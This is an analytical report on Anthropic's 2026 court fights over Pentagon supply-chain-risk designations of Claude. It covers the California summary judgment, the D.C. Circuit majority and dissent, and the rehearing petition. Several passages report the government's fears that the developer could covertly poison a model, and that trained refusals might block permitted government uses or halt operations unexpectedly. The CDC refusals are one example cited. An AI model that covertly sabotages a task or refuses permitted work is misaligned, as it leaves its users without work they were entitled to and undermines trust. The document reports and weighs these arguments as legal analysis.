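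In late August, the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in what Lin called in her judgment "an array of sensitive contexts". She counted those discussions as further evidence that officials did not really believe the company would sabotage its software.

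## The August 2026 judgment for Anthropic in California

In March Lin had predicted that Anthropic would probably win, and on 27 August she granted it summary judgment, which lets a court decide a case without a trial when there is no real dispute about the facts that matter. Anthropic had asked for it on 10 June, and the government made an opposing request two weeks later. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of the 30 July hearing, Parloff (2026) noted that both sides agreed the judge could decide the case from the written record.

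Anthropic had to meet a stricter standard to win summary judgment in August than to win the injunction in March. On summary judgment, a judge must read the evidence in the way that most favors the side that would lose, and may rule against that side only if no reasonable person could find for it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California still ruled for Anthropic on at least part of four of its five claims.

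### The full record

The complete administrative record runs to more than 1,500 pages, but most of them concern how other agencies dropped Claude. The Pentagon's part is about 250 pages. Judging by the page numbers Lin cites, Amodei's January essay and his interview with the New York Times take up more than half of it. Their length doesn't show how much weight officials gave them, but their inclusion was awkward for lawyers who argued that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue." The Pentagon's reasons for the designation, though, came from the four-page Michael Memo.

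At the hearing, Lin said that the government's evidence had, if anything, got worse since March. She saw nothing in the record from 27 February or earlier about whether Anthropic posed a threat, and she asked how she could know that Trump had seen any of the Pentagon's concerns. Parloff reported that James Harlow, who had replaced Eric Hamilton as the government's lawyer, told her to judge the Presidential Directive by what the post itself said. The government therefore had little besides Trump's own words to defend a ban across the executive branch.

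Judges who review an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act normally look only at the agency's file. Lin made exceptions for Thiyagu Ramasamy's statement, which she used as background on how Anthropic delivers Claude, and for Michael's "very close" email, which she admitted as evidence of bad faith. An appeals court might disagree with either exception, but she wrote that her conclusions did not depend on them. The government also had weak grounds to object to Ramasamy's statement, since its lawyers had relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing and had added two later statements by Michael to the record.

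### From backdoors to "trust"

The government had changed its account of the danger. On 17 March Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, after Ramasamy had explained that Anthropic could not do this, Michael wrote only about the risk from new models. By the summer, the government's lawyers said that live access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They now described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might tamper with a model before delivering it.

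Lin counted this shift as evidence of pretext. Lawyers often honestly drop an argument once the other side has disproved it. But Michael's memo had centered on interference during operations, so Hegseth had based the designation mainly on a danger that did not exist.

Harlow made the fullest case that a danger remained. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*, he said the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that the maker followed the specifications, but cannot do the same with an AI model, which he called "staggeringly opaque". He argued that the Pentagon also needs new models regularly, and each one gives the developer another chance to secretly add a guardrail. Anthropic might adopt a new policy position and train it into Claude without disclosing it. Harlow cited the CDC's trouble with the commercial Claude as an example of how a guardrail could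 block a permitted use, and said the next one might put soldiers and civilians at risk.

The Pentagon had to trust its supplier, and Harlow listed the reasons it no longer trusted Anthropic. The company had refused to allow "all lawful uses", and one of its executives had questioned a military operation. Michael had doubts about how the company safeguarded classified details. Anthropic had also made the negotiations public, and Amodei had written a hostile memo to his staff.

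This fear is more believable than the one in the Michael Memo. People who train their values into a model might apply those values to a use they dislike without thinking of it as sabotage. Michael Mongan, for Anthropic, replied that a real saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything and kept quiet.

Some of Harlow's reasons were things Anthropic had said. He argued, correctly, that officials may treat speech as evidence of intent, but relying on those statements made the loss of trust very hard to separate from the speech that Anthropic said had provoked the government.

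Lin rejected the argument about future models for two reasons. First, the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and the government offered no evidence that a planted fault would get past the testers. It also did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found anything. Second, the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so it had time to warn Anthropic and hear its answer. An expert witness might have helped show that tests can miss a well-hidden fault, but the government relied on Michael's assertions, and Lin held that these could not create a real dispute with Ramasamy's detailed account.

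The new theory also conflicted with the government's position in March, when its lawyers argued that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the contract term. Now they wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have spared Anthropic the measures. That reads too much into it, because Hegseth had plainly offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. The government's real problem was that it needed both positions. If signing would have removed the danger, the danger was hardly sabotage, and if it would not have, Anthropic's refusal to sign does not explain the measures.

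### Deciding motive without a trial

Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, and Lin did not address that timing in March. In August she answered that the threat came only after news stories had made the dispute public. The government had also cited an email from Michael that mentioned trust as evidence of earlier doubts about Anthropic, but in it he was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

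She also answered the argument that officials would not have kept negotiating if they had wanted to punish speech. In her view, Michael was trying to close a deal by email while Hegseth and Trump were making a public example of the company, and the government might well have signed quietly afterwards. The evidence fits this explanation, but it also fits the possibility that the government was using the penalty to get better terms.

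That second possibility is a problem at summary judgment. Lin wrote that the accusation that Anthropic tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon was "best read" as a complaint about public pressure. She may be right, but courts normally leave the choice between reasonable readings to a trial. Her ruling is safer where it relies on the explicit complaints about the press in the Michael Memo.

### The Mythos talks as evidence

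Before the hearing, Lin asked whether any agency doing national security work had expanded its use of Claude, including Mythos. Harlow objected that the question called for sensitive information and concerned events that came after the measures. Lin, a former prosecutor, replied that what people do afterward can help show their motives. Harlow said he was not authorized to answer that day and asked for a week to respond if she wanted an answer.

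In her judgment, Lin cited the White House talks and news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos. The government had submitted no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

She was entitled to consider this on the constitutional claims, where a court can look beyond the agency's file, but it is weaker evidence than Michael's email. The talks began more than a month after the designation, and many of the officials who wanted Mythos had played no part in the designation and may simply have disagreed with Hegseth. The reported use at the National Security Agency is stronger evidence than the talks, because the agency is part of the Pentagon.

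### The Pickering question

The government's main new legal argument was that Lin should apply a test that is more lenient to the government when it restricts speech by people who work for it. The test comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had fired a teacher for criticizing it in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court weighed the teacher's interest in speaking against the board's interest in running its schools. The Court extended this balancing to independent contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). An agency has to get work done, so it may sometimes drop a contractor over speech that it could not punish in an ordinary citizen.

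Lin explored the limits of this with a hypothetical drone company that refuses to make lethal drones. The administration puts up billboards calling the company an enemy of the state and warning other businesses away from it. Harlow said that *Pickering* would cover the decision to drop the company, even if officials meant it as a lesson to other contractors, but that the billboards were closer to regulation. He also agreed that the *Pickering* test would not apply if the government barred Bank of America from using Claude to write code unrelated to any government contract.

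Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply because the government had used its sovereign power, the power it has over everyone, rather than its power as a customer. Trump had barred Anthropic from all federal work, and Hegseth had told military contractors to cut off even private business with it. Both men had also publicly denounced the company, which she saw as a warning to other AI companies and contractors.

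This is persuasive for Hegseth's order to contractors, which no ordinary customer could give, but less so for the Section 3252 designation on its own. Keeping a supplier out of national security systems resembles the refusals to award contracts that courts have reviewed under *Pickering*. Mongan answered that the designation was itself an unprecedented use of national security power, covering every such system at once.

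Lin did not have to settle that, because she judged the three measures together. She wrote that the government had conceded she should. In both eyewitness accounts, Harlow seems to resist this, saying that the government is not a monolith and that Trump and Hegseth have different powers, though the transcript may record a clearer concession. The question matters because an appeals court that considered the designation separately could well apply the more lenient test to it.

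Lin therefore also explained why Anthropic would win under *Pickering*. That test requires speech on a matter of public concern, and the government said that Anthropic was only airing a contract dispute. Lin relied on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court recognized that a union's bargaining with the government can raise matters of great public concern. Limits on military AI concern the public at least as much as public employees' pay does.

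The government then had to show that its interests outweighed Anthropic's right to speak. Lin accepted that national security was a weighty interest, but found that the measures went far beyond any reasonable response to a hypothetical risk of poisoning. She also found that the Pentagon had been wrong about the technology, and that officials had continued to court Anthropic while calling it a threat. Only the first of these reasons depends much on treating the measures together, so Anthropic could still have a good case if a court considered the designation alone.

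Lin thought one exchange at the hearing showed the consequences of the government's position. She asked whether officials would violate the First Amendment if they ended a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and Harlow would not answer yes or no. But according to Parloff, Harlow also said that the Supreme Court had never recognized mere dislike of criticism as a legitimate interest, so his answer, though evasive, was less alarming than Lin's summary of it.

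### What the Hesai decision added

Lin's due process ruling had firmer support than in March because of a decision the federal appeals court in Washington issued on 18 August. Hesai Technology, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, was challenging its listing by the Pentagon as a "Chinese military company". The judges applied the "stigma-plus" rule Lin had used in March, which requires harm to reputation to come with a more tangible loss. As Lin described the decision, the label met that test because it harmed Hesai's reputation and made the company automatically ineligible for certain government contracts and financial assistance.

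Anthropic's case fit this pattern closely. Under *Hesai*, losing the right to be considered for federal work was enough, so the company did not need to prove a right to any particular contract. The government argued that Anthropic had suffered no stigma, citing reports from April and June that its revenue was growing. Lin gave the reports little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

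*Hesai* also supported Anthropic's position on advance warning. It requires the Pentagon to notify a company, disclose the unclassified material it plans to use, and let the company reply at least in writing, unless there is a specific need for urgency. Lin saw no principled reason to treat a Section 3252 designation differently, and the government suggested none. It would be strange if the Pentagon owed this warning to a Chinese company accused of military ties but not to an American company with a Top Secret clearance.

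The decision favored the government on the remedy, however. The Washington judges had found only procedural errors, so they sent Hesai's listing back to the Pentagon without canceling it. The government wanted the same treatment for Anthropic's designation, but Lin refused because she had also found that Hegseth misused the statute. If a higher court upheld only her findings on procedure, *Hesai* would be a good precedent for leaving the designation in force while the Pentagon corrected its mistakes.

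### The claims Anthropic lost

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products. In its motion, Anthropic cited four purchasing statutes as examples and mentioned Congress's control of spending, but it had not sued under any of those statutes. The Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a president who exceeds his statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution. Lin concluded that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority for the order.

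That is not a ruling that a president may ban any supplier. Anthropic lost little in practice, because Lin still found that agencies had violated its free speech and due process rights by carrying out the ban. If a president banned a company for a reason unrelated to speech, the company would have fewer grounds to challenge the ban.

The outcome also varied by agency. The last column covers Anthropic's claim that agencies had imposed a penalty no law authorized.

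| Agencies | Free speech and due process | Unauthorized penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, Treasury, State, Energy, Homeland Security, General Services Administration, Office of Personnel Management, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Federal Housing Finance Agency | Anthropic won | Anthropic won |
| Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA | Anthropic won | Government won |
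| Social Security Administration, Federal Reserve, National Endowment for the Arts, Executive Office of the President | Government won | Government won |

The government called the agencies' actions "internal IT housekeeping". Lin disagreed about the first group of agencies, whose officials had announced or ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products because Trump told them to. The second group had taken steps to comply, but she could not tell from the record whether those steps were final decisions.

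Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against the last group, which included the National Endowment for the Arts. Lin had used that agency in March to illustrate how far the ban reached. Trump's order did cover the agency, but the agency apparently never carried it out.

### The final relief and its limits

Lin issued the relief in a separate order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she declared the measures unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them. She canceled the designation and sent the matter back to the Pentagon. She also canceled Hegseth's order to contractors and the steps agencies had taken to carry out Trump's directive.

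The government's brief had ended with a section arguing that "only modest relief is warranted". *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* suggested this might be a sign that the government expected to lose, but lawyers routinely include such arguments in case they lose. The government objected that a court cannot issue a declaration against the president. Lin answered that Trump was not a party and that the relief applied to the agencies. The government also argued that she did not need an injunction if she canceled the measures. She replied that canceling Hegseth's measures would not stop agencies from returning to Trump's.

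Sending the designation back lets the Pentagon try again. Harlow had told Lin that the Pentagon would probably fix any deficiencies and reach the same decision. Mongan did not object to sending it back as a formality, but he saw no lawful way for the Pentagon to designate Anthropic. Under Lin's reading of the statute, the Pentagon would need an actual reason to expect covert sabotage, not just better paperwork.

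The judgment did not restore Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. Agencies can still end their contracts under the ordinary rules, and MeriTalk reported that the judge had left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means. Harlow said the Pentagon would finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, and that many other agencies were using Claude only through other companies or in trials due to end in August. Mongan said most agencies were still working with Anthropic and two had paused their contracts, but he knew of none that had canceled since the March injunction.

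Lin also refused to suspend the new injunction for seven days, though she had suspended the March one for that long. She wrote that the government had been complying with the earlier injunction for five months and had not identified any harm from it.

### The response

Anthropic welcomed the ruling and repeated that it wanted to work with the government, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. In June, 149 former judges had filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for summary judgment.

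Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling. The government's earlier appeal against the March injunction was still pending when the appeals court in Washington ruled in its favor on the Section 4713 designation.

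## The appeals court that upheld the other designation

On 25 September 2026, a month after Lin's judgment, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk label that she had no power to review. Two of the three judges held that Hegseth had lawfully excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under Section 4713 and had not done so to punish speech. The third judge thought the statute did not give him the power to exclude it.

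Anthropic filed this case, number 26-1049, on 9 March, the day it sued in San Francisco. The appeals judges were the first to hear it, so they worked from a written record without a trial judge's findings. They also had less to review than Lin did, because Trump's government-wide ban was not before them. The case concerned the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

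### The request to suspend the designation

On 11 March Anthropic asked the judges to suspend the designation while they considered the case, or at least to decide quickly. It cited its expected losses and the conflict between Hegseth's six-month phase-out and his immediate ban on contractors using Claude, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

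On 8 April, 13 days after Lin granted her injunction, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the designation. According to an extract published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, they accepted that some of Anthropic's losses would be irreparable because it could not recover the money from the government. But they called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported. They gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

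The judges also wrote that a suspension would make the military prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services". That is doubtful, because lifting a ban does not oblige a customer to buy, as Lin had just made clear in her own order. The Pentagon also planned to keep using Claude for months anyway. A suspension would mostly have helped contractors who wanted to use Claude in their Pentagon work. The judges' argument is stronger when applied to those contractors, because the military does not pick every product they use.

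The judges based the order on this balance of harms and left the legal claims for later, but they did grant Anthropic's request for a fast schedule, with oral argument on 19 May.

### The argument and the second petition

By then fifteen groups of outside supporters had filed briefs for Anthropic. The government had one supporting brief, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer later replied to Lin's August judgment in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), arguing that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". On this view, a supplier can be a risk without intending harm.

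At the hearing, Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that an unpredictable tool from a vendor the government did not trust might be enough of a risk to justify the designation. They also asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said of Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic.

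The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models of its kind. Unpredictability alone therefore could not distinguish Anthropic from other vendors, so the government's argument had to rest mostly on distrust of the company.

Two days after the hearing, the judges ordered both sides to file more briefs. On 4 June Anthropic told them it had received the Pentagon's decision on whether to reconsider the designation. The designation stayed in place, and Anthropic's second petition, number 26-1162, joined the first on 24 June, which led to another round of briefs that lasted until August. Henderson would not have required that round, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket.

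### Why the majority saw "ample support"

Katsas wrote the opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) for the Washington appeals court, usually called the D.C. Circuit, and Rao joined it. The opinion begins with how Anthropic makes Claude. The company trains some limits into the model, so that it will not help make biological or nuclear weapons, for example. It also trains Claude to follow a constitution of broader values, such as personal privacy and political freedom. Katsas quoted Amodei, who described the aim as giving the model "a coherent, wholesome, and balanced psychology".

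Anthropic had offered such descriptions to show how carefully it works, but the majority used them as evidence of how much influence a private company has over what a military tool will do. Katsas added that the restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. He also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. In his view, this left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

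The majority then applied the statute to this uncertainty. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to deny or disrupt its use. Katsas and Rao held that Claude presented such a risk. Their reading does not require hostility or a bad motive, and this is Anthropic's main objection to it. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks has shaped the model's design, and a refusal denies the user that function, even if the developer announced the limit beforehand.

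This theory avoids the weakest part of the government's case in California. Thiyagu Ramasamy's evidence had shown that Anthropic could not switch Claude off inside a classified network. But a tendency to refuse is trained into the model, so every copy has it, and it could disrupt an operation partway through without any action by Anthropic. Katsas called this the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

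He acknowledged that the technology could also be misused, but wrote that it was for the president and the defense secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Some deference makes sense here, because judges are poorly placed to say whether a model that refuses too often is more dangerous in war than one that refuses too rarely.

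The evidence for this reasoning is weaker than "ample support" suggests. The refusals that the government's lawyers kept citing in California arose when the CDC was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than the less restricted Claude Gov. If Katsas was referring to the Venezuela raid, the evidence of a dispute over that military operation was one question from an unnamed executive, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

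Meeting the demand that Anthropic refused also would not have removed the danger the majority described. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to sign a contract clause. If Amodei had signed it on 27 February, the Pentagon would have had the same model the next day, with the same trained values and the same chance of an unexpected refusal. The clause might have obliged Anthropic to fix a refusal once it was discovered, which is useful to a customer, but it would not have made Claude more predictable during the first 90 seconds of a missile attack.

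### The speech claim

Katsas wrote that a retaliation claim has three parts: the company engaged in protected speech, the government took materially adverse action against it, and the speech caused that action. He agreed that Anthropic met the first two, because the First Amendment "squarely protects" its advocacy on AI safety and the exclusion plainly hurt it, but he concluded that the claim failed on causation.

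His argument, which Eugene Volokh reproduced at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), is mostly a timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon took no action against it throughout 2024 and 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a share of a $200 million program. When Amodei published his long essay on military AI in January 2026, the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic only after the talks broke down over "all lawful uses".

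Hegseth's post attacking Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" did not sway the majority. Katsas wrote that rhetoric like Hegseth's is rarely a good guide to whether the executive has acted lawfully. He also found that the post was mainly about the contract, since it called Anthropic's conduct a textbook case of how not to do business with the Pentagon and repeated Hegseth's demand for full access to its models.

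The timeline is good evidence that Amodei's opinions alone did not provoke the designation. It rightly gives the ultimatum of 24 February more weight than Lin did, because the ultimatum came before Amodei's public refusal. The Pentagon's patience in January is weaker evidence, since the Pentagon had no substitute for Claude on its classified systems at the time and may have been patient for that reason.

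The more serious omission in the passage Reason reproduces is the Michael Memo's complaint that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas addresses the angry post, but the same grievance is harder to dismiss as a politician's rhetoric when it appears in a memorandum that was supposed to assess a security risk, and on which the Pentagon based much of its case. A court could still decide that Hegseth would have excluded Claude over the contract alone, but it would first have to account for the memo.

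### Notice after the fact

Section 4713 normally gives a company notice and 30 days to respond before an exclusion. Hegseth relied on the exception for urgent national security needs, and Anthropic learned of the decision by email on 4 March, when it was already in effect. The majority found no due process violation, because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest it.

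Anthropic had a chance to seek reconsideration and received an answer by June. This case therefore differs from the one Lin decided in March, when the company had only just seen the reasons for its designation, which it obtained through the lawsuit.

It is less clear why the Pentagon could not have waited 30 days. It had used Claude under the same limits for about a year and meant to keep using it until September. The best answer is that an immediate ban stopped contractors from building Claude into more systems, from which the Pentagon would have had to remove it during a war. But Hegseth could have asked contractors to hold off for a month while Anthropic replied. Anthropic sent the judges a letter about new authority the day after the same court's *Hesai* ruling on advance warning, but the letter did not persuade Katsas and Rao.

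### Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson would have decided the case on the statute. She concluded that Section 4713 did not authorize the action against Anthropic, so she did not reach the First Amendment question, according to Reason. Rozenshtein had urged Lin to take a similar approach in March. Under this approach, a judge does not need to determine Hegseth's motives, because if the statute does not cover this kind of risk, the designation is invalid even if his motives were proper.

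Henderson's remark about malice at the hearing suggests why she disagreed with Katsas and Rao. They asked whether Claude might fail the military when it was needed, while she looked for signs that Anthropic meant harm and found none.

The statute's wording gives her conclusion fair support. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Judges often interpret a catch-all phrase by the examples before it, so that it covers similar things the drafters did not name. Openly selling a product with limits is not much like sabotage.

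The legislative history supports the same conclusion. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own account of the threats behind the law supported a different reading. He conceded that such history does not settle a case. Many judges now give it little weight, although he noted that Supreme Court justices with different approaches to interpretation have recently been willing to look beyond the text.

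The majority also has textual arguments. Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and it wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary", so it apparently wanted the newer law to reach further. But Henderson's side has the better argument about how much further. Every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and much ordinary software stops working when a user breaks the license. If a limit the seller has disclosed counts as manipulation, the only real check left is whether the Secretary finds an exclusion necessary.

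The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), it called the ruling troubling because it widened the range of conduct that can make a company a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of where they stood. Croxton pointed out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) that the government had previously used such labels more typically against companies it suspected of ties to hostile governments.

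### How the two courts came to differ

| | Lin in California | The majority in Washington | Where the difference comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252: risk from "an adversary" | Section 4713: risk from "any person" | The law |
| Actions reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation, taken together | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | The law, which divides the cases between courts |
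| Kind of risk | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also a model that may fail because of limits its developer built in | Partly the law, partly how the judges read it |
| Record | The Pentagon's file, with Ramasamy's account of how Claude is delivered; no sign of planned sabotage | Anthropic's account of Claude's training, past refusals and the disputed operation; enough to justify exclusion | Mostly a different reading of similar facts |
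| Deference | The Pentagon chooses its AI, but a judge tests its motives and whether its measures fit the danger | The president and the Secretary balance the risks | Judicial approach |
| Motive | To punish public criticism | To respond to the refusal of a contract term | A different reading of the same facts |
| Warning | Due before the designation, since nothing was urgent | Prompt notice and a later chance to contest were enough | Both |

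The rulings on the two statutes are compatible. A judge could accept that Anthropic's built-in restrictions "manipulate" Claude under Section 4713 and still deny that, under Section 3252, they "subvert" anything or the company is an adversary. Lin did not have to interpret Section 4713, the broader law.

The difference in scope also explains some of the courts' disagreement about motive. Lin thought the government had gone much too far for a contract dispute, citing measures such as a ban at the National Endowment for the Arts and an order that threatened Anthropic's private business. The Washington judges were not reviewing either of those measures. When the government only removes a product from its own systems and its contractors' work on them, it looks more like it is acting as a customer than retaliating.

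Lin and Katsas also applied slightly different legal tests. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motivating factor, then made the government prove that it would have done the same anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. The difference probably did not decide the outcome, because Katsas saw no causal connection at all.

The two courts' conclusions about Hegseth's motives conflict, and differences in the law do not explain why. Hegseth dated both designation letters 3 March, and in both cases the Pentagon relied on a memorandum from Michael. It seems unlikely that he signed one letter to punish Anthropic's speech and the other only because of a contract term. He could have had either motive or both, but the courts cannot both be right about which was decisive.

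Six weeks before the decision, Tuli (2026) argued in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that courts deciding whether to defer must separate genuine national security judgments from pretextual ones. The Pentagon knows more than any judge about what happens when software fails in combat, but that advantage doesn't extend to why its own Secretary was angry. The majority's treatment of the speech claim would be more convincing if it had examined his reasons as closely as it examined Claude's training.

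### What each side may do now

The Pentagon may refuse to buy from Anthropic and may stop its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. The California judgment still protects almost all other business with Anthropic. Lin canceled the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order against "any commercial activity", and she barred the agencies she ruled against from enforcing Trump's ban. Those agencies can buy Claude or stop using it for ordinary reasons.

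For the three hypothetical contractors described earlier, this means the truck maker can keep its Claude chatbot, but the company that supplies Claude as part of a classified system has lost that business. The position of the programmer who uses Claude Code on military software is the least clear. The government's lawyer told Lin that such use was acceptable, but he was describing the other designation. MeriTalk described the surviving designation as blocking the use of Anthropic's models on defense contracts, so a cautious programmer would stop using Claude Code for that work.

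The ruling could also matter outside the Pentagon, because the head of any executive agency can use Section 4713. A civilian agency that wanted to exclude Claude would have a favorable precedent, but it would still have to follow the statute's steps rather than just cite Trump's post.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was completing its removal of Claude. It said in a September statement that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Taken literally, the statement also covers the National Security Agency, which was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

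A later victory would let Anthropic compete for work on the classified networks again and let contractors use its models without fear of the designation, but it would not put Claude back on those networks. That could still be worth a lot. Reuters reported that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation ahead of its planned stock market listing, a much larger harm than the "relatively contained" one the judges described in April.

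### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider, or the full appeals court to rehear the case ("en banc"). Its petition makes four arguments, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). One is that the majority's reading of the statute gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nothing suggests hostility or a bad motive. Another is that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The Pentagon declined to comment on the filing.

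Anthropic also cited the conflict with Lin's ruling. That is one of its weaker grounds, since appeals courts do not usually rehear a case because a trial judge elsewhere disagreed. Its claim that the case raises "questions of exceptional importance" is more promising. The company warned that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that a week later Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, joined other former security officials and the Catholic theologians in urging the full court to take the case.

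The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear it. He based his prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. But in this case a judge appointed by a Republican president dissented, and no appeals court had interpreted the statute this way before.

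A rehearing would not by itself lift the designation. The court ordinarily sets aside a panel's judgment when it agrees to rehear a case, but the designation is the Pentagon's own act and would stay in force unless the judges suspended it. If they turn Anthropic down, the company can ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

The delay also keeps the government's appeal in California on hold. The Ninth Circuit paused it until the Washington case ends, which will not happen while the petition is pending. The paused appeal concerns only the March injunction, which Lin has since replaced with a final one. To undo her August judgment, the government has to appeal it separately. The Ninth Circuit could then adopt the Washington majority's view of Hegseth's motives, but it would not be bound by it, and it would still have to decide whether Anthropic is an "adversary" that might "subvert" a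 military system.

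## Should companies or public law set the limits on military AI?

Lin began her March order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California by declining to decide whether Anthropic or the Pentagon should judge what Claude can safely do. She called this a "public policy question" that was "not for this Court to answer". The appeals court in Washington later left it to the president and the defense secretary to balance the risks.

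### The case for leaving it to elected officials

Emil Michael argued that a company that adds its own limits to the law is making policy without having been elected. Lin quoted his February remark to reporters that an AI company cannot sell its product to the Pentagon and then refuse to let it "do Department of War things".

The best argument for his position is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon it dislikes, but neither can do much about the chief executive of an AI company. There is also a practical argument that if every supplier wrote its own limits, an officer would need to know which model each system used before relying on it.

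Amodei accepted part of this. According to Sarah Heck, he told Michael that he would respect a decision that the two limits made Anthropic the wrong vendor. The two men therefore disagreed more about whether a seller may attach conditions to a sale than about who commands the military.

Michael's argument is strongest where elected officials have made a rule. The "any lawful use" clause came from a memorandum by Hegseth, and Congress did not vote on it. Hegseth and Michael have a better claim than Amodei to decide, because they answer to an elected president, but Congress has a stronger claim than any of them.

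Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, thought the House and Senate defense bills reflected lawmakers' efforts to check the Pentagon's policy power. What Congress has required therefore matters to the argument that elected officials should decide, and on both of Anthropic's red lines it has required less than Michael implied.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is its own Directive 3000.09, which it revised in 2023. The United States usually defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that patrols a valley and attacks any tank it finds is autonomous, while a missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a pilot is only semi-autonomous.

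The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it sets up a review process. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the judgment test has lacked a clear definition. An officer who chose the valley, the hours and the kind of target might satisfy it without seeing any of the tanks. A weapon that Anthropic refused to support could therefore still comply with the directive.

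The directive is also weaker than a statute, because the Pentagon can rewrite it. Congress had begun to take an interest in military AI before the dispute. Trump signed the defense act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" and a framework for assessing AI models among the act's notable provisions.

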